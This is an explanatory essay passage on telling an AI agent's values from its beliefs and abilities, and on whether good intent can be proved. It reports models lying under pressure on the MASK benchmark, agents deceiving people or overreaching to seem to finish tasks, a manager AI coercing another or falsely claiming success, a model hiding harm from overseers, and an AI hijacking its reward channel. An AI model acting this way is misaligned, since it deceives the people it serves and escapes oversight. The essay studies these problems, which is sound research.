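Some choices are more informative than others. If rain were nearly certain, the walker and the assistant with the wrong utilities would both take the umbrella, so their choices would not show that their utilities differ. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that more uncertain decisions can make it easier to identify how someone weighs one kind of mistake against another, even if that person does not choose optimally.

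Researchers can also learn about a person's mistakes from tasks where they know what the person wants. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions a study that estimated people's driving skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit obstacles. The results could help interpret the same drivers' choices elsewhere, as long as they make similar mistakes there.

### Predicting what an AI will do next

Even if we know an agent's values and assume it chooses rationally, its past behaviour may not reveal enough about its beliefs for us to predict what it will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how patients respond to each, and wants as many of them as possible to be healthy. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood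 pressure.

Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has done and seen, so we can't tell from its record which one it believes. If it believes the first, it will expect treatment A to work for 20 per cent of the new patients and treatment B for 80 per cent, and it will choose B. If it believes the second, it will expect 80 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, and it will choose A.

The record narrows what the AI could believe about the two success rates. It could believe that B's rate is anywhere from 40 percentage points below A's to 80 points above it. Without the record, the range would be from 100 below to 100 above. Observing the AI in more environments can narrow the range further.

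The range widens again if we are unsure what the AI wants. Suppose it is pursuing its own idea of health, which is met in at least 90 per cent of the cases that doctors would call healthy. The lower limit is then 64 points below A, and the upper limit is 82 points above it. If its goal could be anything, we can't predict its choices from the record. These results quantify the bettor's problem, which is that how much we can learn about an agent's beliefs depends on how much we already know about its values.

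### Reactions to new information

Telling an agent the truth can show whether a false belief was at fault, as with the agents that skipped the inspection, but some kinds of information don't help. Suppose the bettor sees a barometer reading that is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. On the belief explanation, the odds of rain rise from 2:1 to 6:1. On the taxi explanation, they rise from even to 3:1, but money is still worth twice as much in the rain. Under either explanation, the bettor will now stake up to £6 on rain to win £1.

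A forecast that the person trusts completely is a better test. If it gives a 50% chance of rain, someone who had thought rain twice as likely as not will now stake only £1, while someone who needs a taxi will still stake £2.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies here, because a complete policy already includes how the person would react to every forecast. We could say that the bettor believed all along that the chance was one half, and that hearing the forecast changed how much they valued money in the rain. The honest Sinister who changes his vote after reading the crash study may likewise have wanted to drive on the left until he read it, and on the right afterwards. To reject these explanations, we have to assume that forecasts and crash studies usually change what people believe, not what they want for its own sake. Baker and colleagues make a similar assumption when they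 keep the student's desires constant during each walk.

This assumption is much weaker than full rationality, and few people would dispute it for a weather forecast. It is less safe for information that might change someone's values, such as a moving account of life in poverty.

### Inspecting the mechanism

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside an agent could settle the question. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably can't beat her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the four tens.

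If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was more than a half. The other would estimate her chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was *less* than a half. The two versions make the same move here, but for different reasons.

Reading the code helps only if its labels are accurate. A variable called "chance of winning" might actually store something else, and a human brain has no labels. To check the variable, an inspector could change the cards and see whether it changes, then change Bob's manner and look again. This should be fairly easy in a program that stores beliefs and goals separately, such as one with a BDI architecture. It is much harder in a neural network that nobody divided up in advance, although some laboratory tests on language models attempt it.

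### Is there a fact of the matter?

If no behaviour could ever distinguish two explanations, perhaps there is no real difference between them. Demski's remark that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation suggests this. So does the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can describe a system by what it acts *as if* it believes. Bellot and colleagues adopt this view for their purposes, and give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description is useful if it predicts what bears do, whatever is going on in their heads. But if two such descriptions always make the same predictions, their usefulness gives us little reason to call one true and the other false.

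The theorems do not show that an agent has no particular values or beliefs behind its behaviour. If we know only that two numbers multiply to 12, we can't tell whether they are 3 and 4 or 2 and 6, but someone may still have written down a particular pair. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner is only a rule for getting from rewards to actions, and many different mechanisms could follow the same rule.

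Whether an agent has separate values and beliefs seems to depend on how it works. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 78 degrees when its owner wanted 73. Someone may have set the dial to 78, or the dial may be set to 73 and the thermometer may read five degrees too low. The heating behaves the same way under either fault, but anyone who opens the thermostat can see which one it has. A simpler thermostat may have only a metal strip that bends as the room warms and a screw that sets how far the strip must bend to switch off the heating. If the screw is in the wrong position, nothing in the device determines whether its target or its thermometer is wrong.

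People seem more like the thermostat with separate parts, though less tidy. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella, bring in the washing and cancel a picnic, so the same belief serves many goals. Someone who only hates getting wet may take the umbrella but leave the washing out. We would expect this pattern if people had beliefs that they could use for whatever they wanted, but it doesn't refute the contrived explanations, which can fit any behaviour.

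The difference also matters for repairs. Turning the dial down to 68 would bring the room to 73 even if the thermometer was at fault. But if the thermometer also controlled a fan, the fan would still come on five degrees too late.

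## How do experiments on AI models separate inability from unwillingness?

Behaviour alone can't settle whether an agent's values or its beliefs were at fault, but experimenters can also test what the agent is able to do and compare that with what it does. OpenAI made this comparison with Codex, a language model it had trained to write computer programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) calls a system *misaligned* if it is "capable" of doing a task we want it to do but "chooses" not to, and incompetent if it lacks the ability.

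This criterion requires evidence of ability from somewhere other than the failure itself. If Codex writes a program with a bug in it, the bug doesn't show whether Codex could have written a better one. The paper therefore counts a model as capable of a task if a differently worded prompt gets the model to do it, or if a little extra training does, provided that the training draws out an ability instead of adding one. A model also counts as capable if it can do something else that requires the same ability. To count as misaligned, the model must also be able to tell when the user wants that task done and when they want something else.

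The test gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three worked examples that were either correct or contained subtle bugs, such as counting one step too many. Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Because the correct examples had shown that Codex could write better programs, the paper concludes that it was misaligned.

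Codex might have written bad code only because the input was unfamiliar, but the paper calls this unlikely because Codex's training data contained many similar bugs. The paper also assumes, without testing it, that Codex could recognise the instruction to write correct code. Even if both points hold, nothing suggests that Codex wanted to write bugs. It had learned to continue a text in the same vein, so it followed bad code with more bad code. "Can but doesn't" describes many faults, including that of a weak-willed agent like Sam, who pours another glass against his own judgement.

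### How much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned the comparison into a score. Their *goal-directedness* is roughly the share of its abilities that a model uses towards a goal someone gives it. Write π for the way the model actually behaves, π<sub>0</sub> for acting at random, and π<sub>c</sub> for any way of behaving that is open to an agent with the model's abilities. If R is the result that each achieves, then

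$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

where E stands for the average. A model that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks, and that picking two at random gives an average height of 15 cm. Its accuracy when measuring blocks as a separate task predicts an average of 16.6 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by the predicted gain, which is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. A second model measures less accurately, so its predicted average is only 16 cm, and its towers do average 16 cm. It builds shorter towers than the first model but scores 1, because it performs as well as its measuring ability allows.

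Everitt and colleagues used four tasks, with three, four or five simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
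| Plan and Execute | The same, but also build the towers, despite distractions and moves that sometimes go wrong | The same, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Measure, plan and build | All of these |

To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers recorded its errors in the separate tests and simulated 10,000 attempts at the full task with similar errors. In the tallest-tower task, for example, each simulation added measurement errors to a real set of block heights and picked the two blocks that then seemed tallest.

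The experiments covered eight models, all now old, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They took place in March and April 2025, with each task run 30 times for each number of blocks. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. These two seemed to fall slightly short on the Information Gathering and Combined tasks, but the margin of error was too wide to be certain.

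The shortfall often came from measuring too little. A single reading was typically off by about 10 per cent, and models could take any number of readings. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm. No block was taller than 10 cm, so at least three of these readings were too high. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block again, but added "for now, I'll proceed" and built towers whose heights were less equal than they could have been.

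Goal-directedness differed from performance. No model did the Plan and Execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well as in the separate building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect in the separate test but no better than the others at the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. The models' ranking on goal-directedness stayed roughly the same across tasks.

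Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told its answer didn't matter. This suggests that a lack of ability was not the only thing holding it back, though even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

A larger task also involves a longer text, which can make language models less accurate. To check whether this explained the results, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the separate steps within one long conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation. They also usually understood how to combine the steps, although on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best one.

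The method assumes that models try harder on the small tests than on the full task. If the model in the tower example had been just as careless when measuring a single block, the simulations might have predicted 16.2 cm instead of 16.6, and the model would have received a perfect score of 1. A model that deliberately did badly on the ability tests would likewise seem to be trying its best but lacking the ability.

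A low score also doesn't show that a model has bad values. Everitt and colleagues measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly. A model with those aims would stop measuring early, much as a person might decide a neater tower isn't worth the effort.

### Knowing and doing

Gemini 1.5 Pro at least wrote that it should measure again. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied how often a model works out the right action and then takes a different one. The study used Gemma2, a family of small and medium-sized Google models, in a game with a set of buttons that pay out varying amounts. The player must choose between pressing the best button found so far and trying others that may be better. A standard rule adds a bonus to each button's average payout, larger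 for buttons the player has rarely tried, and picks the button with the highest total.

Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma2 model to write out this rule, calculate the totals and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87 per cent of the time, but even then it pressed that button in only 21 per cent of cases. In 58 per cent, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction puts this figure at 64 per cent).

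This resembles weakness of will, but the model had no obvious temptation to resist. Its training may simply never have properly connected its calculations to its choices. When the experimenters had it try every button at the start, it played almost as well as the standard rule, so its main difficulty was exploring.

After Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma2 model further by rewarding its results in the game, it tried 12 per cent more of the buttons. A bonus for pressing new buttons raised the share it tried from 50 to 70 per cent. It is harder to say whether the model had been able to explore all along. The Codex criterion counts training as evidence of ability only if it draws out an ability the model already had. The 30,000 rounds of updates might instead have created a new habit, and the criterion offers no sharp way to tell which happened.

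### Honesty and accuracy

A model that says something false may be mistaken or lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated these by finding out both what a model believes and what it says under pressure. To find its belief, they asked a neutral question three times, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. For yes-or-no questions, they added two related questions to check that the answers were consistent. They also gave the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to draft a press statement for an organisation that would benefit from the falsehood.

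By their definitions, a model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief is false. The actual poverty rate was 11.4 per cent. The model may or may not lie about it, and its belief may be true or false, so there are four possibilities.

| What the model believes | What it says under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
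| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

In the last row, the false belief and the lie cancel out. Someone who checked only the statement would find nothing wrong with it.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of them, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Across 27 models, more training compute correlated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty (−0.60). When the experimenters removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement was true, its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdict 83.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4o could usually identify its own lies, so it is hard to attribute them to ignorance.

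Some prompts in this test directly ask for a falsehood, so a model that lies may just care more about following instructions than about honesty, rather than want people to be deceived. Ren and colleagues found some support for this. Models that placed a higher value on honest acts, when asked to choose between outcomes, lied less. Telling an older model, Llama-2-7B, to be honest raised its honesty score by about 12 points, so it had already been able to answer more honestly.

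Some later models did much better. *MASK* (2025), a public ranking by Scale AI, the data company that helped create the benchmark, scores models by how often they don't lie. By September 2025 the top score was about 96 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95 per cent with extended reasoning, against 72 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without it. So more capable models aren't necessarily less honest. But evasive answers and cases where the model has no clear belief also count as not lying, and they make up about 25 to 35 per cent of all responses. If the share is 30 per cent, a model with a score of 96 states what it believes only 66 per cent of the time. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that there are published MASK results for few of the leading models released since the original paper.

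Inability and dishonesty can also occur in the same episode. In *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) put one AI in charge of another that refused to do a task. The manager might be unable to get the task done, but it could still report the failure truthfully. The results differed clearly by developer, and Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor falsely claimed success.

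### Reading beliefs and plans from a model's activations

The MASK benchmark infers a model's beliefs from its answers. Researchers can also look at a model's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. They train a small program called a *probe* to predict some fact from these numbers. If the probe works on new cases, the activations contain information about that fact.

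In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined probes with tests of behaviour. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes to a goal square, one step at a time. The model could see the whole maze, which measured between 7 and 15 squares on each side. About 87 per cent of its moves were the best available, and it did worse in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

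Some mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door and the key was useless, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. It may have believed that it would need the key, or it may have been drawn to keys for their own sake. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which fits either explanation. Their probes could not distinguish between the two because they did not test for information about keys.

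In the mazes without keys, the probes predicted whether each square contained the model, the goal, a wall or open space, and were right for roughly 70 per cent of squares. The resulting maps were blurry, but the probes' best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were on average less than two squares off.

Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's moves made sense on these decoded maps. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the decoded map had been correct. These moves look like mistakes by an agent that was heading for the goal but was wrong about where things were. An observer who saw only the moves couldn't have told them from moves by an agent that wasn't trying.

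The figure needs some caution because a wrong map will sometimes match a wrong move by luck. A map that pointed at random to one of the three other directions would match a third of the wrong moves. In the mazes with the most walls, the decoded maps matched 37 per cent, only slightly more. They matched 88 per cent in mazes with few walls, but several routes through those mazes are often equally good, which makes lucky matches more likely. Overall, the decoded maps also predicted the model's moves less well than the real mazes did (82.5 per cent against 87). Arghal and colleagues think this is partly because they reduced each blurry map to a single position for the model and another for the goal. Allowing several candidate positions improved the match, although it also gives any move more chances to fit.

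A separate probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Before the model had written out any reasoning, the probe got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It got the first five moves all right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The activations therefore seem to contain a rough plan before the model writes anything. After the reasoning, the probe was better at predicting the first move, at 66 per cent, but worse at predicting sequences of five moves or more. The accuracy of the decoded maps also fell from 75 to 60 per cent. Reasoning may shift what the activations represent from the layout of the maze towards the model's next move.

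A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model might not use it. Experimenters can test this by changing the information and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. They saw no effect when they did this in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had found the map. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model read the maze or just before it gave its move. It is therefore unclear whether the model uses the decoded maps to choose its moves.

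### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another approach is to give a model the same task many times and see how its mistakes vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided errors into two parts:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as consistently pursuing the wrong goal, and variance as being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal. They call the share of total error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

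Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. Even on the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain the pattern.

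Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, but this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

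Error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error drops from 20 to 3, but error-incoherence rises from 20 to 67 per cent.

Bias is also not the same as having wrong goals. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 10 mg, and four models recommend doses to many patients.

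| What is wrong with the model | Doses it recommends | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learned the dose from a misprint | Always 14 mg | 16 | 0 |
| It wants to harm patients | Always 14 mg | 16 | 0 |
| It is unsure of the dose and guesses | 6 or 14 mg, equally often | 0 | 16 |
| It wants to harm patients and varies the dose to avoid suspicion | 6 or 14 mg, equally often | 0 | 16 |

All of the error in the model that learned from the misprint is bias, though nothing is wrong with its values, while the model that varies the dose has terrible values and no bias. Pointing out the misprint would correct the first model in the table but not the second, even though those two have the same bias and variance.

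Hägele and colleagues define bias on multiple-choice questions as a tendency to pick a specific wrong answer, as a model with a false belief would. When larger models show less bias on science questions, the most likely reason is that they know more science. Distinguishing bias from variance is still useful for choosing a remedy, because averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts but did not change bias.

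Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers train models towards a badly specified goal, the resulting bias could come to dominate as the models become more capable. Some evidence from 2026 points that way. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no agents taking egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded in August that the agents involved in a hacking incident had apparently been trying to understand how their test was scored. Their behaviour looks more like competent work towards something nobody had asked for than like an industrial accident.

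## Can it be proved that an agent will keep trying to act well?

Tests on AI models cover only the situations somebody thought to try and the versions that already exist. A guarantee about intention would also have to cover new situations and any later version the agent makes of itself. A mathematical proof can in principle cover all of these. For example, a test might show that a program gave an even number for each of a thousand whole numbers, but anyone who reads the program and sees that it doubles its input can prove that the result will be even for every whole number.

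Proving that an agent will keep trying to act well may be easier than proving that it will succeed. Suppose a traffic controller estimates how many accidents each side of the road would cause and picks the side with the lower estimate. We can prove that it will always pick the side it *estimates* to be safer from its program alone, since the program just compares two numbers. We would need to know a great deal about drivers and roads to prove that it will pick the side that is actually safer.

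Such a proof still assumes that the computer runs the program correctly. *Technical definitions of FAI* (Yudkowsky, 2005) describes an assurance that would hold given the AI's starting data, its starting code and chips that behave as their designer specified. Yudkowsky thought engineers could handle faulty chips by estimating how often errors occur and making sure that no single flipped bit could destroy the system.

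### Proving an invariant

In 2001 Yudkowsky doubted that proof could do much for AI. He proposed, as a "Law of Pragmatism", that any kind of thinking that people can formalise, or implement in a provably correct way, is "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence". For example, the formula for expected utility is easy to write down, but no real mind has the computing power to apply it to every possible action. A real mind has to use shortcuts that the formula leaves out, such as working on one part of a plan at a time.

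By 2005 he wanted a proof. He defined Friendliness as an *invariant* that a self-improving AI provably obeys, meaning a property that stays the same through every change. The AI would verify its own code.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A chess program's search for good moves may be too messy to prove much about, but if a short final step rejects illegal moves, we could prove that the program never makes one by examining that step alone. An AI's methods of inventing plans could likewise stay messy if a simpler part of the program decided which plans and self-modifications to accept. The doubt from 2001 still partly holds, though, because checking whether a plan is good for people takes far more intelligence than checking whether a chess move is legal.

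Proof is attractive because small risks add up when an agent changes itself many times. If each change independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the agent's values, the chance that they survive 1,000 changes is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

With a one-in-a-million risk per change, it would be 99.9 per cent. Proofs might make errors that rare, unless the program that checks them has a flaw, which could affect every change at once.

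### The reward channel

A proof can also be correct but useless. Yudkowsky's example is based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which maximises the reward it receives through a "reward channel". The example uses a version that someone could build, which people reward by pressing a big green button. Its designers prove that it will keep maximising its reward channel however much it improves itself.

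The AI might then redirect the channel to a counter in its own memory and increase the counter. The counter would still fit the formal definition of a reward channel, so the theorem would still be true, but the button would no longer matter. Even if the channel kept working as Hutter specified, the AI would reshape everything within its reach to keep the reward at its maximum, with no regard for human lives.

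The proof guarantees that the AI's aim will stay the same, whether or not that aim is good. For example, a similar proof could guarantee that the manufacturer who votes for the dangerous side of the road will never start caring about the people who crash.

Yudkowsky divided the task of building a friendly AI into four problems:

1. Describe a class of invariants precisely enough to make it possible to prove that a self-improving AI stays within them.
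2. Given an invariant, design an AI that proves that it will follow it. The proof may rest on an assumption, such as the consistency of the usual axioms of arithmetic.
3. Find a reliable way to translate a human intention into an invariant.
4. "Intend something good."

The designers of the AI with the green button failed to translate what they had in mind into what they wrote down. Programmers usually just hope that the two match. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to check this too, by examining the whole process that created it, including its fallible programmers, and reporting anything that a person would call a mistake. He hoped for perhaps 90 per cent confidence in this check, far less than for the hardware. Even a perfect proof about the code would then leave a one in ten chance that the AI was faithfully preserving the wrong thing. He had not worked out how to do the check, and it seems to require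 an AI that already knows a lot about what people would call a mistake.

### The Löbian obstacle

A problem in logic makes it hard to design an AI that proves it will follow an invariant. Suppose an agent, A, acts only after proving that the action is safe. Its proofs use a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic. A is deciding whether to build a more capable successor, B, that will also act only after proving in T that the action is safe.

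A can't approve B by predicting everything B will do, because an agent that could do that would already be as capable as B. It has to argue in general terms:

1. B will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever B does will be safe.

A can confirm the claim about B's rule by reading B's program. The trouble is the claim that whatever T proves is true, because A would have to prove this within T. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed what happens when a system vouches for itself. Write □φ for "T proves φ", and T ⊢ for what T does in fact prove. Then for any statement φ,

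$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi),\ \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi.$$

T can therefore prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it also proves. For example, if T could prove that any proof of "it is safe to drop a refrigerator on a crowd" would be correct, T would also prove that statement. An agent that could prove this for every statement could prove that every action was safe, so it could not use its proofs to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

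Löb's theorem follows from a result of Kurt Gödel's, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves that if it proves φ, then φ is true.
2. Add to T the assumption that φ is false, and call the larger system T′. T′ can conclude that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. So T′ has proved its own consistency.
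4. By Gödel's result, T′ must be inconsistent.
5. Assuming that φ is false therefore leads to a contradiction in T, which means that T proves φ.

This only prevents A from trusting B in advance. If B shows A a proof, A can check it line by line and accept the conclusion without assuming anything about T's other proofs. But A would then have to check each of B's actions for as long as B existed. Limiting the length of B's proofs would help in principle, since A could go through every possible proof below the limit before building B. That search would take A far longer than B's own work, and a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and time makes a much faster method unlikely.

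### Partial remedies

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They studied agents that approve building very similar agents, and called them *tiling* agents because the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system than its own. Let T<sub>0</sub> be arithmetic, let T<sub>1</sub> be T<sub>0</sub> with the added principle that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T<sub>10</sub> can trust a successor that uses T<sub>9</sub>. But after ten generations the agent uses T<sub>0</sub> and can't approve a successor. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, which conflicts with the aim of self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but thought these only partly solved the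 underlying puzzle.

An agent that trusts its successors too easily has a different problem. Suppose someone has to press a button once, and any day will do. Today's agent concludes that its successor will press the button, so it doesn't press it itself. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. MIRI's researchers call this the *procrastination paradox*.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed this work in *Vingean Reflection*, a technical report MIRI announced in *New report* (2015), and asked how an agent could reason reliably about much more intelligent future versions of itself. They thought real agents were unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but considered proof the best available model of reasoning about a mind whose choices one cannot predict.

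### Agents that reason with probabilities

Most agents have to act on probabilities, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport built on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025) to look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would leave itself as it is.

Some agents would not. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

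$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 100-\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10=45$$

dollars. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is simply a loss, so an agent that considers only what it can still gain will refuse. If this agent learned of the arrangement before the toss, it would want to turn itself into one that pays. Its values would stay the same, but it would have a reason to change how it makes decisions. In 2009 Dai proposed *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to in advance. An agent that follows this theory pays the $10 without having to rewrite itself first.

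Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent that chooses all its future responses at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. This isn't very surprising, because the agent leaves no decisions for its later self to make. The assumption that it chooses everything at once is also unrealistic, since no powerful agent could work out every response in advance.

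An agent that decides as it goes along may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or red button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability *q* to pressing green the other time, green is worth 10*q* and red 5(1 − *q*). It will press red if *q* is below one third, even though pressing green both times would be better, so it would gain by modifying itself.

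The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* excludes such cases by assumption. It shows that an agent of this kind never strictly prefers to modify itself, but it covers only modifications that fix a single response to a single situation. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how valuable its future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a short working note, relaxes this assumption. If the agent undervalues its future choice by 0.1, a modification can look better than it should by at most 0.1. The agent might therefore still decide to modify itself.

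These theorems also assume that an agent can reason about its own reasoning, which is difficult with limited computing power. *Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or refuted. The probabilities improve over time so that no bettor with a practical strategy could exploit them for unlimited gains. The method also works for some statements about its own probabilities. But Demski and colleagues point out that its early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a serious problem for an agent that is supposed to act on its earliest commitments. They suggest further conditions that might lead to "more realistic (if still woefully unrealistic)" theorems.

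### Rice's theorem and containment

Other researchers have argued that any attempt to prove an AI safe must fail. Their arguments start from the *halting problem*, which is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program and every input. In 1953 Henry Rice generalised the result to any property of a program's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives for each input, that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem says that no algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. A question that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case is called *undecidable*.

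*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. Suppose we had an algorithm, Harm, that could always determine whether a program would harm people.

1. Take any program M and input I. Running M has no effect outside the computer.
2. Write a new program that runs M on I and then, if M stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if M stops.
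4. Harm could therefore tell us whether any program stops on any input.
5. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no algorithm could stop a superintelligence whenever it was going to do harm and let it run otherwise. They write that at best we would have to accept a small rate of error.

But we can choose which errors a checker makes. The theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for *every* program, and many programs are easy to judge. For example, a program that only counts down from ten to zero will certainly stop. A checker could approve only the programs it can prove safe. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would reject some harmless ones. It might have to reject a program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and does something harmful if it finds one, but nobody needs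 to build an AI like that.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, acknowledging that engineers already prove the correctness of some restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think such proofs can't help with a superintelligence, because its programmers would use a language that can express any computation and its input would be the state of the world. But programmers can also write simple, checkable programs in such a language, and a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as it does for the program that doubles numbers. Their objection is stronger against proofs about harm than against proofs about intention, because proving that an action will do no harm requires a model of the world.

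Rice's theorem may not apply to intention, since it covers only properties that depend on a program's outputs. Agents that behave identically can have different values, as the competing explanations of Sam's drinking showed. Whether a program stores a particular utility function and acts on it depends on how the program is built. Designers could prove this about a program they had written for the purpose, but a trained neural network's goals are hard to locate, so it is unclear what anyone would be trying to prove.

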